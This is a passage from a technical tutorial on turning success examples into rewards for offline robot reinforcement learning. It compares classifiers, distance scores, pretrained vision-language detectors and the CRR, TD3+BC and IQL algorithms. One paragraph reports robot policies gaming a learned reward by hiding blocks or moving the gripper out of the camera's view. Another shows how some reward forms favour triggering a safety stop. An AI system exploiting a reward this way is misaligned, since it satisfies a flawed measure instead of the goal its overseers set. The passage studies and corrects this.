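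Garg and colleagues also combine estimation with training. In each round, they estimate $\eta$, remove that share of the unlabelled images from the negatives, starting with the highest-scoring, and retrain the classifier on the rest. In a test that divided ten kinds of small photographs into two groups, with a true share of 0.5, the average error of the estimate was 0.026 with a strong network and 0.225 with a simple one. With the strong network, the final classifier was 82.7% accurate, compared with 77.2% for the non-negative loss, even though the non-negative loss was given the true $\eta$. On handwritten digits, the two methods were about equally accurate. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) uses best bin estimation.

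With so few examples, however, the estimate is crude. If the engineer held back ten of her twenty photographs and all ten exceeded the threshold, the 90% confidence bound of Garg and colleagues would allow an error of up to 43% of the estimate. She would do better to count the open drawers in 200 randomly chosen logged images. If the true share were 25%, her estimate would typically be off by about three percentage points. She needs to count images rather than attempts. If a quarter of the attempts succeed, but the drawer is open only for the last fifth of each successful attempt, $\eta$ is 0.05.

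If she takes her examples out of the log instead of photographing them separately, the share of successes among the remaining images falls. For example, if $\eta$ is 0.25 and half of the successes become examples, the share falls to 0.14. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this noticeably harms methods that do not account for the drop.

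No algorithm won on every dataset, and some early, simple methods did well, so the choice of algorithm may matter less than careful tuning. Without labelled failures, one can tune the classifier by measuring how often a held-out success photograph scores above a held-out logged image. With a perfect classifier, the photograph scores above every failure and, on average, above half of the hidden successes. The expected result is therefore $1 - \eta/2$, where $\eta$ is the fraction of logged images that show success, or 0.875 when $\eta = 0.25$. A clearly higher result means that the classifier is using something other than success, such as the lamp.

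### Early frames, altered images and half of the log

The positive-unlabelled loss determines roughly how many logged images should resemble the examples, but not which ones, so a classifier can still achieve a low loss by detecting only an irrelevant feature such as the lamp. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, which introduced ORIL, tests further ways to keep the classifier from relying on irrelevant features or memorising its training data.

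One of them comes from the earlier method of Żołna and colleagues, TRAIL (task-relevant adversarial imitation learning). At the very start of an attempt, neither an expert nor a half-trained controller has done anything useful yet. If a classifier can tell their first frames apart, it must be using something irrelevant, such as the lighting or the position of a spare block. TRAIL compares the first ten frames of each episode and penalises the classifier for telling them apart. In ORIL's offline version, the loss is

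$$L(\mathcal{D}_E, \mathcal{D}) - \mathbf{1}\bigl[\bar D(\mathcal{D}'_E) > \bar D(\mathcal{D}')\bigr]\; L(\mathcal{D}'_E, \mathcal{D}'),$$

where $\mathcal{D}_E$ is the set of demonstrations, $\mathcal{D}$ is the log, the primes denote early frames and $\bar D$ is an average score. Whenever early demonstration frames score higher on average than early logged frames, the second term reverses the cross-entropy loss for those frames, so that training unlearns the difference.

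The engineer's success examples have no early frames, but Żołna and colleagues found that frames of random behaviour in the two settings worked about as well. She could therefore photograph the closed drawer in the same session, with the same lamp and clutter, and pair these pictures with early frames from the log. The lamp would then distinguish the two sets, so the constraint would penalise the classifier for using it.

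Image augmentation changes each training image at random. TRAIL and ORIL vary the brightness, contrast and saturation, crop and rotate the image, and add noise. This makes individual images harder to memorise and weakens cues such as lighting. In experiments by Żołna and colleagues, robots that practised lifting a block among distracting blocks scored about 180 out of 200 with both TRAIL and augmentation. They scored about 10 with TRAIL alone and 30 with augmentation but no constraint on early frames. The changes must leave success visible, so a crop that cuts off the drawer front would do harm.

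ORIL also trains the classifier on only half of the log, then uses the classifier to score the whole log. Training pushes the scores of images in the first half towards zero, even if they show successes, but if the classifier has merely memorised those images, this doesn't lower the scores in the second half. The engineer should divide the log by attempts, so that neighbouring frames, which are almost identical, don't end up in different halves. She could also train a second classifier on the other half, so that every image is scored by a classifier that was not trained on it.

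### What each safeguard contributed

The ORIL experiments show how these choices affect the final policy. The researchers changed only the reward and always trained the policy with CRR. The robot earned 1 for every step in which the task was done, out of 400 steps. The table gives the average return and its standard deviation over three runs for two of the four simulated tasks:

| Source of the reward | Slide | Stack Banana |
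|---|---|---|
| Classifier with positive-unlabelled loss | 214 ± 13 | 257 ± 7 |
| Classifier with TRAIL constraint | 224 ± 19 | 178 ± 25 |
| Classifier with neither | 173 ± 13 | 232 ± 8 |
| Flat labels | 58 ± 10 | 208 ± 5 |
| True rewards | 312 ± 9 | 300 ± 3 |

All three classifiers used augmentation and half of the log. The flat labels gave a reward of 1 to every demonstrated state and 0 to every other state, as a fully memorising classifier would.

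On Slide, each safeguard added 40 to 50 points, and the difference between them was well within the variation between runs. On Stack Banana, the TRAIL constraint did worse than no safeguard at all. The positive-unlabelled loss helped on both tasks and was the best variant overall, so it is the safer default, but on Slide it remained almost 100 points below the result with the true rewards.

Flat labels did much less damage on Stack Banana, and how harmful zero labels are depends partly on the quality of the log. Flat labels would be worse for the engineer because her photographs contain no transitions, which would leave the policy with nothing to learn from. In ORIL, some transitions were still rewarded because the demonstrations included actions and were part of the policy's training data.

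The positive-unlabelled loss did well although its $\eta$ was probably wrong. The researchers set $\eta$ to 0.5 for every task, but about a quarter of the manipulation episodes succeeded, though that share is somewhat uncertain. They chose each successful episode as a demonstration with probability 1/16, so the 189 demonstrations for Slide suggest that about 38% of episodes succeeded, and the 298 for Stack Banana about 60%. The loss in their published algorithm also lacks the non-negative floor. Augmentation and the divided log may have limited the damage, but no experiment tested the loss without them.

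Researchers still commonly set $\eta$ by hand. For example, one comparison method in *SafeMIL* (2025) uses a mirrored version of the loss, with labelled bad behaviour in place of labelled successes, and treats $\eta$ as a hyperparameter.

### Positive-unlabelled rewards during practice

ORIL's corrected loss comes from *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019), which developed it for robots that practise. Xu and Denil started from adversarial imitation, in which a classifier learns to tell demonstrations from the robot's own attempts and its score serves as the reward. As the robot improves, more of its attempts succeed, and each success becomes another false negative. The classifier can then separate the two sets only by using irrelevant details. To address this, Xu and Denil treated the attempts as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures and trained the classifier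 with the non-negative loss.

They compared the corrected classifier with the ordinary one on a simulated walker and two robot-arm tasks, lifting an object and stacking blocks. Both did well on the walker. The corrected classifier produced near-expert lifting from 50 demonstrations and, from 200, much better stacking than the ordinary one, though still below the expert. On the lifting task, the ordinary classifier gradually stopped recognising demonstrations it had not trained on as successes, while the corrected one still recognised all of them.

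The classifier labelled everything a failure when $\eta$ was too low and everything a success when it was too high. Of the values Xu and Denil tried for lifting, 0.5 worked best, but they warn that the best value varies with the task and the number of demonstrations. ORIL later used 0.5 throughout. Xu and Denil also kept $\eta$ fixed during practice, although the true share of successes rises as the robot improves. In a fixed log, that share stays constant.

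Xu and Denil also used the method to find where a learned reward is reliable. Here the positives are the states on which a separate reward model was trained, and the robot's own experience is the unlabelled set. They set the reward to zero for any state that the classifier scores at 0.5 or less. Without this check, a robot in the lifting task dropped the object and moved its gripper out of the camera's view, where the reward model wrongly predicted a high reward. In the stacking task, the robot learned to hide all the blocks from the camera. The check removed the reward in both cases. The same idea could reduce rewards for logged states that look unlike any labelled image.

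### Adding labelled near misses

A set of real failures is more informative than any of these corrections. Xu and Denil derived a loss that combines labelled successes, labelled failures and unlabelled data, but left testing it to later work. The simpler choice is to train an ordinary classifier on labelled successes and failures, provided the failures include hard negatives, which look almost like successes.

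*PAKT* takes this approach, with about twice as many images of failure as of success for each assembly task. The operator deliberately includes failures in which a part is only partly inserted, seated at an angle or, for a memory module, touching the wrong slot. A small classifier on top of a pretrained image network trains on both sets of images with cross-entropy for only 100 steps and is then frozen. The robot receives a reward of 1 when the classifier's score exceeds 0.85 and 0 otherwise. After practising with this reward, the robot completed 98% to 100% of its final attempts on the four tasks. The researchers credit these hard negatives with reducing false positives, but they report no comparison without them, and human corrections during training also contributed to the robot's success.

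*RoboReward* (2026), which trains a general reward model for many tasks, does provide such a comparison. It cuts videos of successful attempts short, just before the task is done, and labels the clips as less successful. Leaving these clips out raised the model's error on the paper's benchmark from 0.845 to 1.075. The error hardly changed on the part of the benchmark from a platform with many natural failures in the training data. This suggests that artificial near misses help most where real failures are scarce. *RoboFailAtlas* (2026) collects real failures, which make up about 70% of its 124,354 recorded attempts and are sorted into 36 types.

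However, general near misses do not cover every failure that a classifier can mistake for success. When Luo and colleagues repeated their drawer experiment with rewards from a version of RoboReward, wrong-drawer failures increased in all three runs. A classifier for one drawer needs negatives that show the mistakes possible in that scene. The engineer could photograph her drawer open by a centimetre, the drawer below it fully open, and the gripper on the handle of a closed drawer, then mix these pictures with failures she found in the log.

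## Scoring states by distance or with a pretrained model

A success classifier must learn from twenty photographs which visual differences matter, and it can fail by memorising the photographs. The engineer could instead give each logged state a higher reward the closer it is to the nearest photograph, or score states with a model pretrained on large collections of images and video. But the distance includes every measured difference, whether or not it matters, and a pretrained model may not capture the distinction her task depends on.

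### Distance to the nearest example

Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *SEABO*, score a logged transition by searching an expert demonstration for the most similar transition. If $d$ is the Euclidean distance between the two, the reward is

$$r = \alpha \exp\!\left(-\frac{\beta\, d}{|\mathcal{A}|}\right),$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is how many numbers make up an action, $\alpha$ is the largest possible reward and $\beta$ sets how quickly the reward falls with distance. The method trains no network, and it labels a million transitions in about a minute without a graphics processor.

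Here, a transition consists of $s$, $s'$ and the action, if the demonstration recorded it. A success example has only $s$. The formula can also compare single states, although Lyu and colleagues tested it only with whole demonstrations.

Suppose the engineer could measure two numbers in every state: how far the drawer is open and how far the gripper is from the handle, both in centimetres. She has two success examples. The drawer is open by 20 cm in both, with the gripper on the handle in one and 12 cm away in the other. With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.5$ and four numbers per action, the reward is $\exp(-d/8)$:

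| Logged state | Drawer opening | Gripper to handle | Distance to nearest example | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost fully open | 18 | 1 | 2.2 | 0.76 |
| Half open | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.29 |
| Closed, gripper on handle | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0.08 |
| Fully open, arm far away | 20 | 40 | 28 | 0.03 |

The last state is a success, but it gets a lower reward than a state with the drawer closed because the arm is far from its position in either example. The method cannot learn that the arm's position is irrelevant. The engineer would have to add an example with the arm far away or leave out the arm's position.

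Units matter just as much. If she recorded the drawer opening in metres and the gripper distance in centimetres, a closed drawer with the gripper on the handle would be only 0.2 from an example and would earn 0.98. Changing $\beta$ has a similar effect. At $\beta = 0.1$ the closed drawer in the table would earn 0.61, and at $\beta = 5$ even the half-open drawer would earn almost nothing. Lyu and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 5 and found that 0.5 or 1 worked best. The search must also be reliable. When they replaced their search tree with HNSW, a faster approximate method, the total score on nine datasets fell from 713 to 386.

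### Matching a whole attempt to a demonstration

Nearest-neighbour scores can reward a robot for doing nothing. For example, if a demonstration has three states, with the drawer closed, half open and open, a logged attempt that leaves the drawer closed for three steps matches the first state at every step and earns full reward. Comparing transitions instead of states helps, because the drawer moves between steps in the demonstration but not in the logged attempt, but this difference is small when the steps are short.

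The method OTR, which Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Optimal Transport for Offline Imitation Learning*, deals with this by matching each attempt to the demonstration as a whole. Every one of the $T$ logged states has a weight of $1/T$, and every one of the $T'$ expert states must receive a weight of $1/T'$. Optimal transport finds the cheapest way to assign the weights, given a cost $c$ for matching two states. If $\mu^*_{t,t'}$ is the weight that goes from logged state $t$ to expert state $t'$, the reward is

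$$r(s_t) = -\sum_{t'=1}^{T'} c(s_t, s^e_{t'})\,\mu^*_{t,t'}.$$

If the cost is the difference in drawer opening, a third of the motionless attempt's weight must still go to the half-open state and a third to the open one. Its total cost is $(0+1+2)/3 = 1$, so its rewards sum to $-1$, while an attempt that opens the drawer has a total cost of 0. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes these weights as a soft map of which parts of the two trajectories correspond.

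However, the matching ignores order. An attempt that starts with an open drawer and closes it passes through the same three states, so it also receives no penalty. If the log contains both opening and closing attempts, the states need to include something that tells them apart, such as the drawer's velocity.

OTR needs whole demonstrations, though not their actions. With a single success photograph $s^*$, all the weight falls on that photograph, and the reward becomes $-c(s_t, s^*)/T$, which depends only on the distance to the goal. With twenty photographs, each attempt must spread its weight equally over all of them, so a successful attempt is penalized for ending with the arm in only one position. OTR also needs the log to consist of whole attempts, whereas SEABO can label individual transitions.

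### Familiarity as a distance

Chaudhary and Behera (2025), in *From Novelty to Imitation*, use a network's prediction error in place of an explicit distance. Their method, ReLOAD, starts with a network $f$ whose weights are random and never change. A second network $g$ learns to reproduce the output of $f$, but only on expert transitions. The reward for a logged transition is then

$$r(s,s') = -\lVert f(s,s') - g(s,s')\rVert_2^2.$$

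The error should be small for transitions like those in the demonstration and larger for others. Training takes 100 small batches, and the whole procedure adds less than a minute to the 20 minutes that offline reinforcement learning takes.

Chaudhary and Behera support ReLOAD with a theorem that the average error over the log exceeds the average error over the expert data. They assume that the error is above the expert average in some region that the expert never visits. This assumption is not enough, because if the region is tiny and the error is near zero in the other unvisited states, the log's average can be lower than the expert's. Even a correct theorem about averages would not show that the reward ranks individual transitions properly, so the evidence for ReLOAD comes from its experiments.

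The same networks could take single success states as input, but Chaudhary and Behera did not test this. With twenty photographs, the scores would depend heavily on how $g$ generalizes to other images. A closed drawer in the same lighting as the photographs could produce a smaller error than an open drawer in different lighting.

### How well distance scores work

All three methods have results on the same nine D4RL locomotion datasets, in which simulated bodies run or hop. Each learner received one demonstration and trained with IQL. On D4RL's scale, a score of about 100 per dataset corresponds to an expert:

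| Source of the reward | Total score on nine datasets |
|---|---|
| True rewards | 692 |
| ORIL's success classifier | 589 |
| OTR | 686 |
| SEABO | 713 |
| ReLOAD | 733 |

The classifier's total is low partly because it scored only 30 on one hopping dataset, where OTR scored 93. SEABO did almost as well when the demonstration contained no actions, with a total of 708. On AntMaze, where a simulated ant has to reach a place in a maze, the totals for SEABO and ReLOAD were also above those for the true rewards.

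The ranking of methods in the table is less certain than the finding that distances can match true rewards. The table's figure for ORIL comes from the OTR experiments, but Chaudhary and Behera report only 434 for ORIL on the same datasets. That is 155 points lower, a larger difference than the 47 points between ReLOAD and OTR.

These tests are also easier than the drawer problem. The demonstration was the best attempt in the same dataset, so the dataset contained behaviour very similar to it. The demonstration also covered every stage of the task, which gave the learner a signal throughout. With success examples alone, all the early stages are far from any example and earn similar, low rewards, so the offline algorithm has to propagate value back from the end of the task. The states were exact measurements of joints and speeds rather than camera images, which Lyu and colleagues left to future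 work.

### Distance in a pretrained representation

The lamp would affect a distance between raw pixels more than a slightly open drawer would. A representation $\phi$, a network that turns each image into a list of numbers, can give more useful distances if it learned from its training data what changes as people carry out tasks.

*Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training* (Ma, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022) introduces VIP, which learns such a representation from Ego4D, a large collection of first-person videos of everyday activities. VIP treats the last frame of each clip as a goal $g$ and assigns a reward of $-1$ to every earlier frame, so a frame's value depends on how many steps remain before the goal. It trains $\phi$ so that the negative distance $-\lVert\phi(o)-\phi(g)\rVert_2$ serves as the value of an image $o$. Training doesn't require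 recorded actions, so ordinary video is enough.

For a robot task, the user supplies a goal image, and each step earns the reduction in distance:

$$R(o_t,o_{t+1}) = \lVert\phi(o_t)-\phi(g)\rVert_2 - \lVert\phi(o_{t+1})-\phi(g)\rVert_2.$$

If the distances along an attempt are 10, 7, 8 and 2, the rewards are 3, $-1$ and 6. A robot that moves back and forth gains no reward overall, because each retreat subtracts as much as the advance added.

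Ma and colleagues tested the reward on a real robot arm, using it to weight behaviour cloning on about 20 demonstrations for each of four tasks. Compared with plain cloning on the same features, the weighting raised success from 50% to 100% on closing a drawer, from 50% to 90% on pushing a bottle, from 10% to 60% on placing a toy melon and from 20% to 90% on folding a towel. Each figure comes from only ten attempts, but the gains are large. When they trained the representation on the 20 demonstrations alone, every attempt failed, so the human videos were essential.

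Representations that work well as input to a policy can still give poor rewards. Weights from R3M, an earlier network trained on the same videos, helped with the drawer and the bottle, but policies trained with them never placed the melon or folded the towel. When Ma and colleagues strengthened a search for high-reward action sequences in a simulated kitchen, success rose to 44% with VIP but often fell with the other representations, because the stronger search found more errors in their rewards. VIP's rewards closely followed hand-written ones on just 8 of the 12 kitchen tasks, and on some of those only from certain camera positions.

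VIP can use isolated success states as its goal images. The simplest way to use all twenty photographs would be to score each state by its distance to the nearest one in VIP's representation. This would combine VIP with SEABO's search, but neither study tested it. The real-robot data consisted of demonstrations, not a log with many failures. According to *Dream2Reward* (2026), a later method called LIV learns from similar videos but lets the user describe the goal in words.

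### Vision-language models as success detectors

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. The engineer could give it the video of an attempt and ask whether the robot opened the drawer. She would then need no success examples, but she could still use her photographs to estimate how often the model misses a real success.

Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, trained a model called Flamingo to answer such questions. One test involved a robot that inserted or removed gears of three sizes. People had labelled 101,789 attempts, and each of the six tasks also had its own image classifier for comparison. The table gives the range of balanced accuracy over the six tasks. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on successes and on failures, so guessing scores 50%:

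| Test data | Task-specific classifiers | Flamingo |
|---|---|---|
| Same conditions as training | 97–99% | 82–96% |
| Camera on the other side | 51–86% | 76–91% |
| Extra objects in the basket | 72–94% | 82–96% |

The classifiers were better than Flamingo in familiar conditions, but when the camera moved, some became useless, while Flamingo lost less than ten points. For a fixed log from a single camera, the first row matters most, unless somebody moved the camera during the months when the log was recorded.

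Flamingo still needed labels despite its broad pretraining. In a simulated house, its accuracy was close to chance before additional training. Afterwards it reached 83% on new attempts at familiar tasks but only 59% on new tasks, while people achieved about 88%. Du and colleagues also used the detectors to select attempts for behaviour cloning. Policies trained on Flamingo's selections inserted the large gear in 30% of attempts, compared with 33% for the classifier's, so a few points of detector accuracy made little difference on this task.

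### General reward models in 2026

More recent models are meant to score any robot task without new labels. The larger model in *RoboReward* rates the end of an attempt from 1 (no progress) to 5 (complete). The paper's benchmark contains 2,831 attempts whose scores a person checked. On average, the model's scores differed from the checked scores by 0.67 points, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5 mini, 0.81 for GPT-5 and 0.91 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind built for robotics. GPT-5 mini had screened the labels, and the human checkers saw its reasoning, which may have made GPT-5 mini look more accurate than it is. Accuracy varied with the robot and the scene. The RoboReward model's average error was 0.10 on one collection of pick-and-place attempts and 1.39 on a two-armed robot that handled towels.

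A physical arm then continued to practise with the scores as rewards. Its success rate at pulling a drawer open rose from 10% to 80% with RoboReward, 45% with Gemini Robotics-ER and 90% with a person giving the rewards. Its success rate at placing a toy monkey on a towel rose from 5% to 50% with RoboReward, 10% with Gemini Robotics-ER and 75% with a person. Each figure comes from 20 attempts.

Gemini Robotics-ER sometimes scored near misses as successes. In one video, the gripper slipped to the side of the handle and the drawer stayed closed, but the model scored the attempt 5 out of 5. Its description of the video included a firm grasp and a pull that never happened. It also gave a 5 when the gripper was still holding a monkey above the towel, and only a 2 when the robot had opened a drawer. Both kinds of error mislead a policy, but false successes are especially harmful because they reward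 failures.

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested vision-language models on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. The best models were nearly perfect when success meant that an object had visibly moved. On assembly tasks that depend on contact between parts, no model exceeded a balanced accuracy of 0.60. When the evidence was unclear, the models tended to label the attempt a success.

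An accuracy of 0.60 is of little use for labelling a log. Suppose a quarter of the engineer's 5,000 attempts succeeded, and a detector correctly classifies 60% of the successes and 60% of the failures. It would mark 750 successes and 1,500 failures as successful, so two thirds of the attempts it rewarded would be failures.

FailBench and RoboReward reach opposite results on whether specialised training helps. RoboReward's training reduced the error of its underlying model from 0.89 to 0.67. In FailBench, Navasardyan and colleagues found that models trained to detect robot failures did worse than the general models they started from. One likely reason for the difference is that RoboReward's test data resembled its training data. Most of the test attempts came from the same collections, though the tasks were different, and many were artificial failures of the same kind as those used in training.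 In FailBench, 75% of the failures occurred naturally. The FailBench result is therefore the better guide for anyone with a new robot.

*Robometer*, whose trouble with wrong drawers was described earlier, learns to predict progress in each frame and to compare whole attempts. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) tested it on about 10,000 simulated attempts in each of four groups of tasks. It was almost perfect on the group that varied the objects, perhaps because its training data included similar scenes. It was noticeably weaker on the groups that tested spatial relations and long tasks.

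Scores for single moments are less reliable than scores for whole attempts. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) points out that general vision-language models are not trained to give smooth or consistent scores from one robot state to the next. A policy can then earn reward from fluctuations unrelated to progress. Scoring each attempt once, at its end, avoids this. Labeling the drawer log this way would take 5,000 queries, compared with half a million to score every image.

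### Which score suits which task

Distances are the best choice when examples are few and the state is a short list of meaningful measurements. They work with a single example, and there is no classifier to memorise it. The drawer task barely needs them, because anyone who could measure the drawer's opening could write the rule directly. They are more useful when success involves many measurements, such as the positions of several objects on a table. In that case, SEABO's formula is the easiest to adapt to isolated success states, while OTR is worth considering only if the user has whole demonstrations.

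A trained classifier works better than a distance or a pretrained model when success differs from failure in one small detail. Almost any general distance places a fully seated memory module close to one that is a millimetre too high, and current vision-language models are bad at judging this kind of contact. PAKT trained small classifiers that handled such tasks well, but it used thousands of labelled images per task, including hard negatives.

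A pretrained reward model is the natural starting point when the user has no examples or labels for the task. Opening a drawer is among the easier tasks for such a model because the motion is visible, provided the robot could open only one drawer in the cabinet. If it could open several, the engineer's photographs and a set of near misses are useful again, because a small classifier like PAKT's could learn from them which drawer the robot should open.

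## Turning scores into rewards and training a policy on them

Once the engineer has scores, she follows the same procedure whether they come from a classifier, a distance or a pretrained model. She converts the scores into rewards, attaches a reward to every transition in the log, and runs an offline reinforcement learning algorithm on the result. A poor choice of conversion can teach the robot to leave the drawer closed even if every score is correct.

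### The form of the reward

There are four common ways to convert a classifier's score $D(s)$:

| Reward | Formula | At a score of 0.1 | At a score of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | $D$ | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Log-probability | $\log D$ | −2.30 | −0.11 |
| Log density ratio | $\log\frac{D}{1-D}$ | −2.20 | 2.20 |
| Threshold | 1 if $D > 0.5$, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 |

These formulas never rank a lower-scoring state above a higher-scoring one. But reinforcement learning adds and averages rewards, so their sizes matter too. Suppose one action always leads to a state with a score of 0.5, while another leads to a score of 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability. If the reward is the probability, the two actions are equally good. If it is the log-probability, the safe action is better, with a reward of −0.69 against an average of −1.20. If it is the density ratio itself, $D/(1-D)$, the risky action is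 better, with an average of 4.56 against 1.

The right formula also depends on the classifier's training loss. The density ratio is $D/(1-D)$ with the cross-entropy loss, whereas $D$ itself is proportional to the ratio with the positive-unlabelled loss, so $\log D$ gives the log density ratio up to a constant. Using $D/(1-D)$ in that case would exaggerate the differences between the highest-scoring states.

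Both logarithms are very sensitive to extreme scores. A score of 0.000001 becomes a reward of −13.8, so one overconfident mistake can outweigh many ordinary rewards. Clipping the reward to a fixed range limits this effect. A threshold avoids the problem but needs a suitable cut-off. PAKT used 0.85, with a classifier trained on labelled failures. If a quarter of the log consists of successes, an ideal cross-entropy classifier never gives a score above 0.8, so no state would receive a reward with PAKT's cut-off.

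### Bias from the end of an attempt

Suppose that ordinary states score 0.1, an open drawer scores 0.9 and $\gamma = 0.99$. An attempt ends when the drawer opens, and the algorithm counts no reward after that. The returns of three possible attempts are:

| Reward | Opens the drawer at step 10 | Wanders for 100 steps | Triggers a safety stop after 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1.8 | 6.3 | 0.3 |
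| Log-probability | −22 | −146 | −6.8 |
| Log density ratio | −19 | −139 | −6.5 |
| Threshold | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The probability reward is always positive, so every extra step adds reward and the robot earns the most by wandering. The two logarithmic rewards are negative in ordinary states, so the robot earns the most by ending the attempt as fast as it can, even by triggering a safety stop. Only the threshold reward makes opening the drawer the best choice, because ordinary states earn zero.

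The mistake is to treat the end of an attempt as worth zero when zero isn't a neutral value. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) describes this bias in GAIL, a popular adversarial imitation method. The remedy is to add an absorbing state, which the robot enters when an attempt ends and never leaves, and to learn a reward for it. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) counts that reward at every later step, discounted as usual. If the reward is a constant $r_{\text{abs}}$, the return from the final step $T$ onwards is

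$$R_T = r_T + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\, r_{\text{abs}},$$

where $r_T$ is the reward for the final step itself.

If the reward stays at 0.9 forever after the drawer opens, opening it at step 10 gives a return of about 82, while a safety stop, which leaves the drawer closed forever, gives only 10. Opening the drawer is now also the best outcome under both logarithmic rewards. When every attempt lasts forever, adding a constant to all rewards changes every return by the same amount, so it no longer matters whether the rewards are positive or negative.

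The engineer can fix the value that follows each true ending at $0.9/(1-0.99) = 90$ after an opened drawer and 10 after a safety stop. If a recording stopped only because time ran out, she should use the estimated value of the last image as usual, since the robot could have carried on.

### How CRR, TD3+BC and IQL use the rewards

All three algorithms learn a Q-function from the rewards and then a policy from the Q-function, but they differ in how they keep the policy near the log. Consider a state in which the gripper is on the handle of the closed drawer. The log contains three actions there:

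| Action | Share of logged actions | Q-value |
|---|---|---|
| Pull | 20% | 0.9 |
| Hold still | 50% | 0.5 |
| Release | 30% | 0.1 |

**CRR** updates the Q-function towards $r + \gamma\,Q(s', a')$, where the current policy supplies $a'$. It then trains the policy to copy logged actions, with a weight $f$ that depends on the Q-function:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\bigl[f(s,a)\,\log \pi(a \mid s)\bigr].$$

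The weight depends on the advantage, which is an action's value minus the average value of the policy's own actions. In the binary version, the weight is 1 if the advantage is positive and 0 otherwise. A policy that starts by imitating the log has an average value of 0.46, so it keeps pulling and holding but drops releasing. Its average then rises to 0.61, above the value of holding, so only pulling remains after the next round. The exponential version uses $\exp(\text{advantage}/\beta)$ as the weight. With $\beta = 0.2$, one round gives probabilities of 73% for pulling, 25% for holding and 2% for releasing.

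Every action that CRR copies comes from the log, so a wrong score can only change which logged actions the policy prefers. Wang and colleagues prove that the policy chooses only logged actions when states and actions can be listed in a table. A neural network can still produce actions between the logged ones, so the restriction is only approximate in practice. CRR's performance also depends on how it is implemented. In *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023), it fell by 20.8% without a second Q-function to guard against overestimates, and by 16.5% without layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside the network at a steady scale.

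**TD3+BC** also learns two Q-functions and uses the smaller estimate, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains reduces overestimation. Its policy maximises $\lambda$ times the Q-value minus the squared distance from the logged action. Suppose the action is a single number from −1 (push) to 1 (pull), and $Q$ rises by 10 per unit. With $\lambda = 0.05$, the policy chooses an action 0.25 above the logged one, whether the rise in $Q$ is real or comes from a wrong score. If the error made $Q$ rise more steeply, the policy would move further from the logged action.

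The size of the rewards affects this balance, so Fujimoto and Gu set $\lambda$ to 2.5 divided by the average absolute value of $Q$. Multiplying every reward by ten then has no effect on the balance, but adding a constant does. If attempts never end and $\gamma = 0.99$, adding 1 to every reward adds 100 to every value. An average of 50 would become 150, $\lambda$ would fall to a third, and the policy would stay three times as close to the logged actions. Results barely changed when Fujimoto and Gu replaced 2.5 with 2 or 3, but they worsened on some tasks with 1 and 4.

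The penalty also weights good and bad logged actions equally. If half the logged actions are pushes at −1 and half are pulls at 1, the penalty is smallest at 0, an action that isn't in the log. CRR or IQL is therefore safer for a log of mixed quality.

**IQL** keeps unlogged actions out of value learning altogether. It fits a state value $V(s)$ to the Q-values of logged actions by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,|\tau - \mathbf{1}(u<0)|\,u^2\bigr], \qquad u = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

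At $\tau = 0.5$ this gives the ordinary average, 0.46 in the example. At $\tau = 0.9$, actions better than $V$ count nine times as much as worse ones, and $V$ rises to 0.73. As $\tau$ approaches 1, $V$ approaches 0.9, the value of the best logged action. IQL then updates $Q(s,a)$ towards $r + \gamma V(s')$.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* explains why IQL learns $V$ and $Q$ separately. If the drawer occasionally slid open by itself after the robot let go, a single upper estimate over outcomes would overvalue letting go. IQL averages over each action's outcomes and favours high values only when comparing actions.

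Finally, IQL copies logged actions with weights $\exp(\beta(Q-V))$. At $\beta = 5$, the probabilities are 73%, 25% and 2%, the same as for exponential CRR. IQL multiplies the advantage by $\beta$, whereas CRR divides the advantage by $\beta$. Subtracting a different baseline changes all the weights in a state by the same factor, so the two algorithms differ mainly in how they learn values. Both become more selective if the rewards grow, so the engineer should adjust $\beta$ whenever she changes the form of the reward.

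### What a policy constraint cannot correct

A policy constraint protects against high values for actions missing from the log, such as wrenching the handle sideways, but not against a wrong score on a state that the log covers well.

Suppose the log contains hundreds of attempts that opened the drawer below the correct one, and the classifier scores both open drawers at 0.9. The lower drawer takes 10 steps to open and the upper one takes 20. If success lasts forever, opening the lower drawer is worth 82 and opening the upper one 75. The Q-function accurately estimates returns under the wrong reward, so all three algorithms favour the lower drawer. More data of the same kind would make that estimate more precise. Pessimism does not help either, because the actions that lead to the lower drawer are all in the log. The engineer has to correct the score, for example with labelled near misses.

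### ORIL's results on demonstrations and mixed data

*Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* contains the main test of the whole procedure. Its method, ORIL, trains a classifier on demonstrations and unlabelled attempts. For every transition in the data, the reward is the classifier's probability for the state the transition leads to. ORIL then trains a policy on these rewards with the binary version of CRR. Training the classifier beforehand or alongside the policy gave similar results.

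Four tasks used a simulated arm with camera images. The researchers had 8,000 recorded episodes per task, of which 161 to 298 served as demonstrations and the rest as the unlabelled log. Episodes continued after success, so ORIL could use a positive reward without the bias described above. The table compares average returns on two of the tasks:

| Method | Slide | Stack Banana |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning the demonstrations | 181 | 129 |
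| Cloning all the data | 103 | 210 |
| ORIL | 214 | 257 |
| CRR with true rewards | 312 | 300 |

ORIL beat both kinds of cloning on all four tasks, and the better kind of cloning varied by task. ORIL reached 86% of the return from training with the true rewards on Stack Banana and 69% on Slide.

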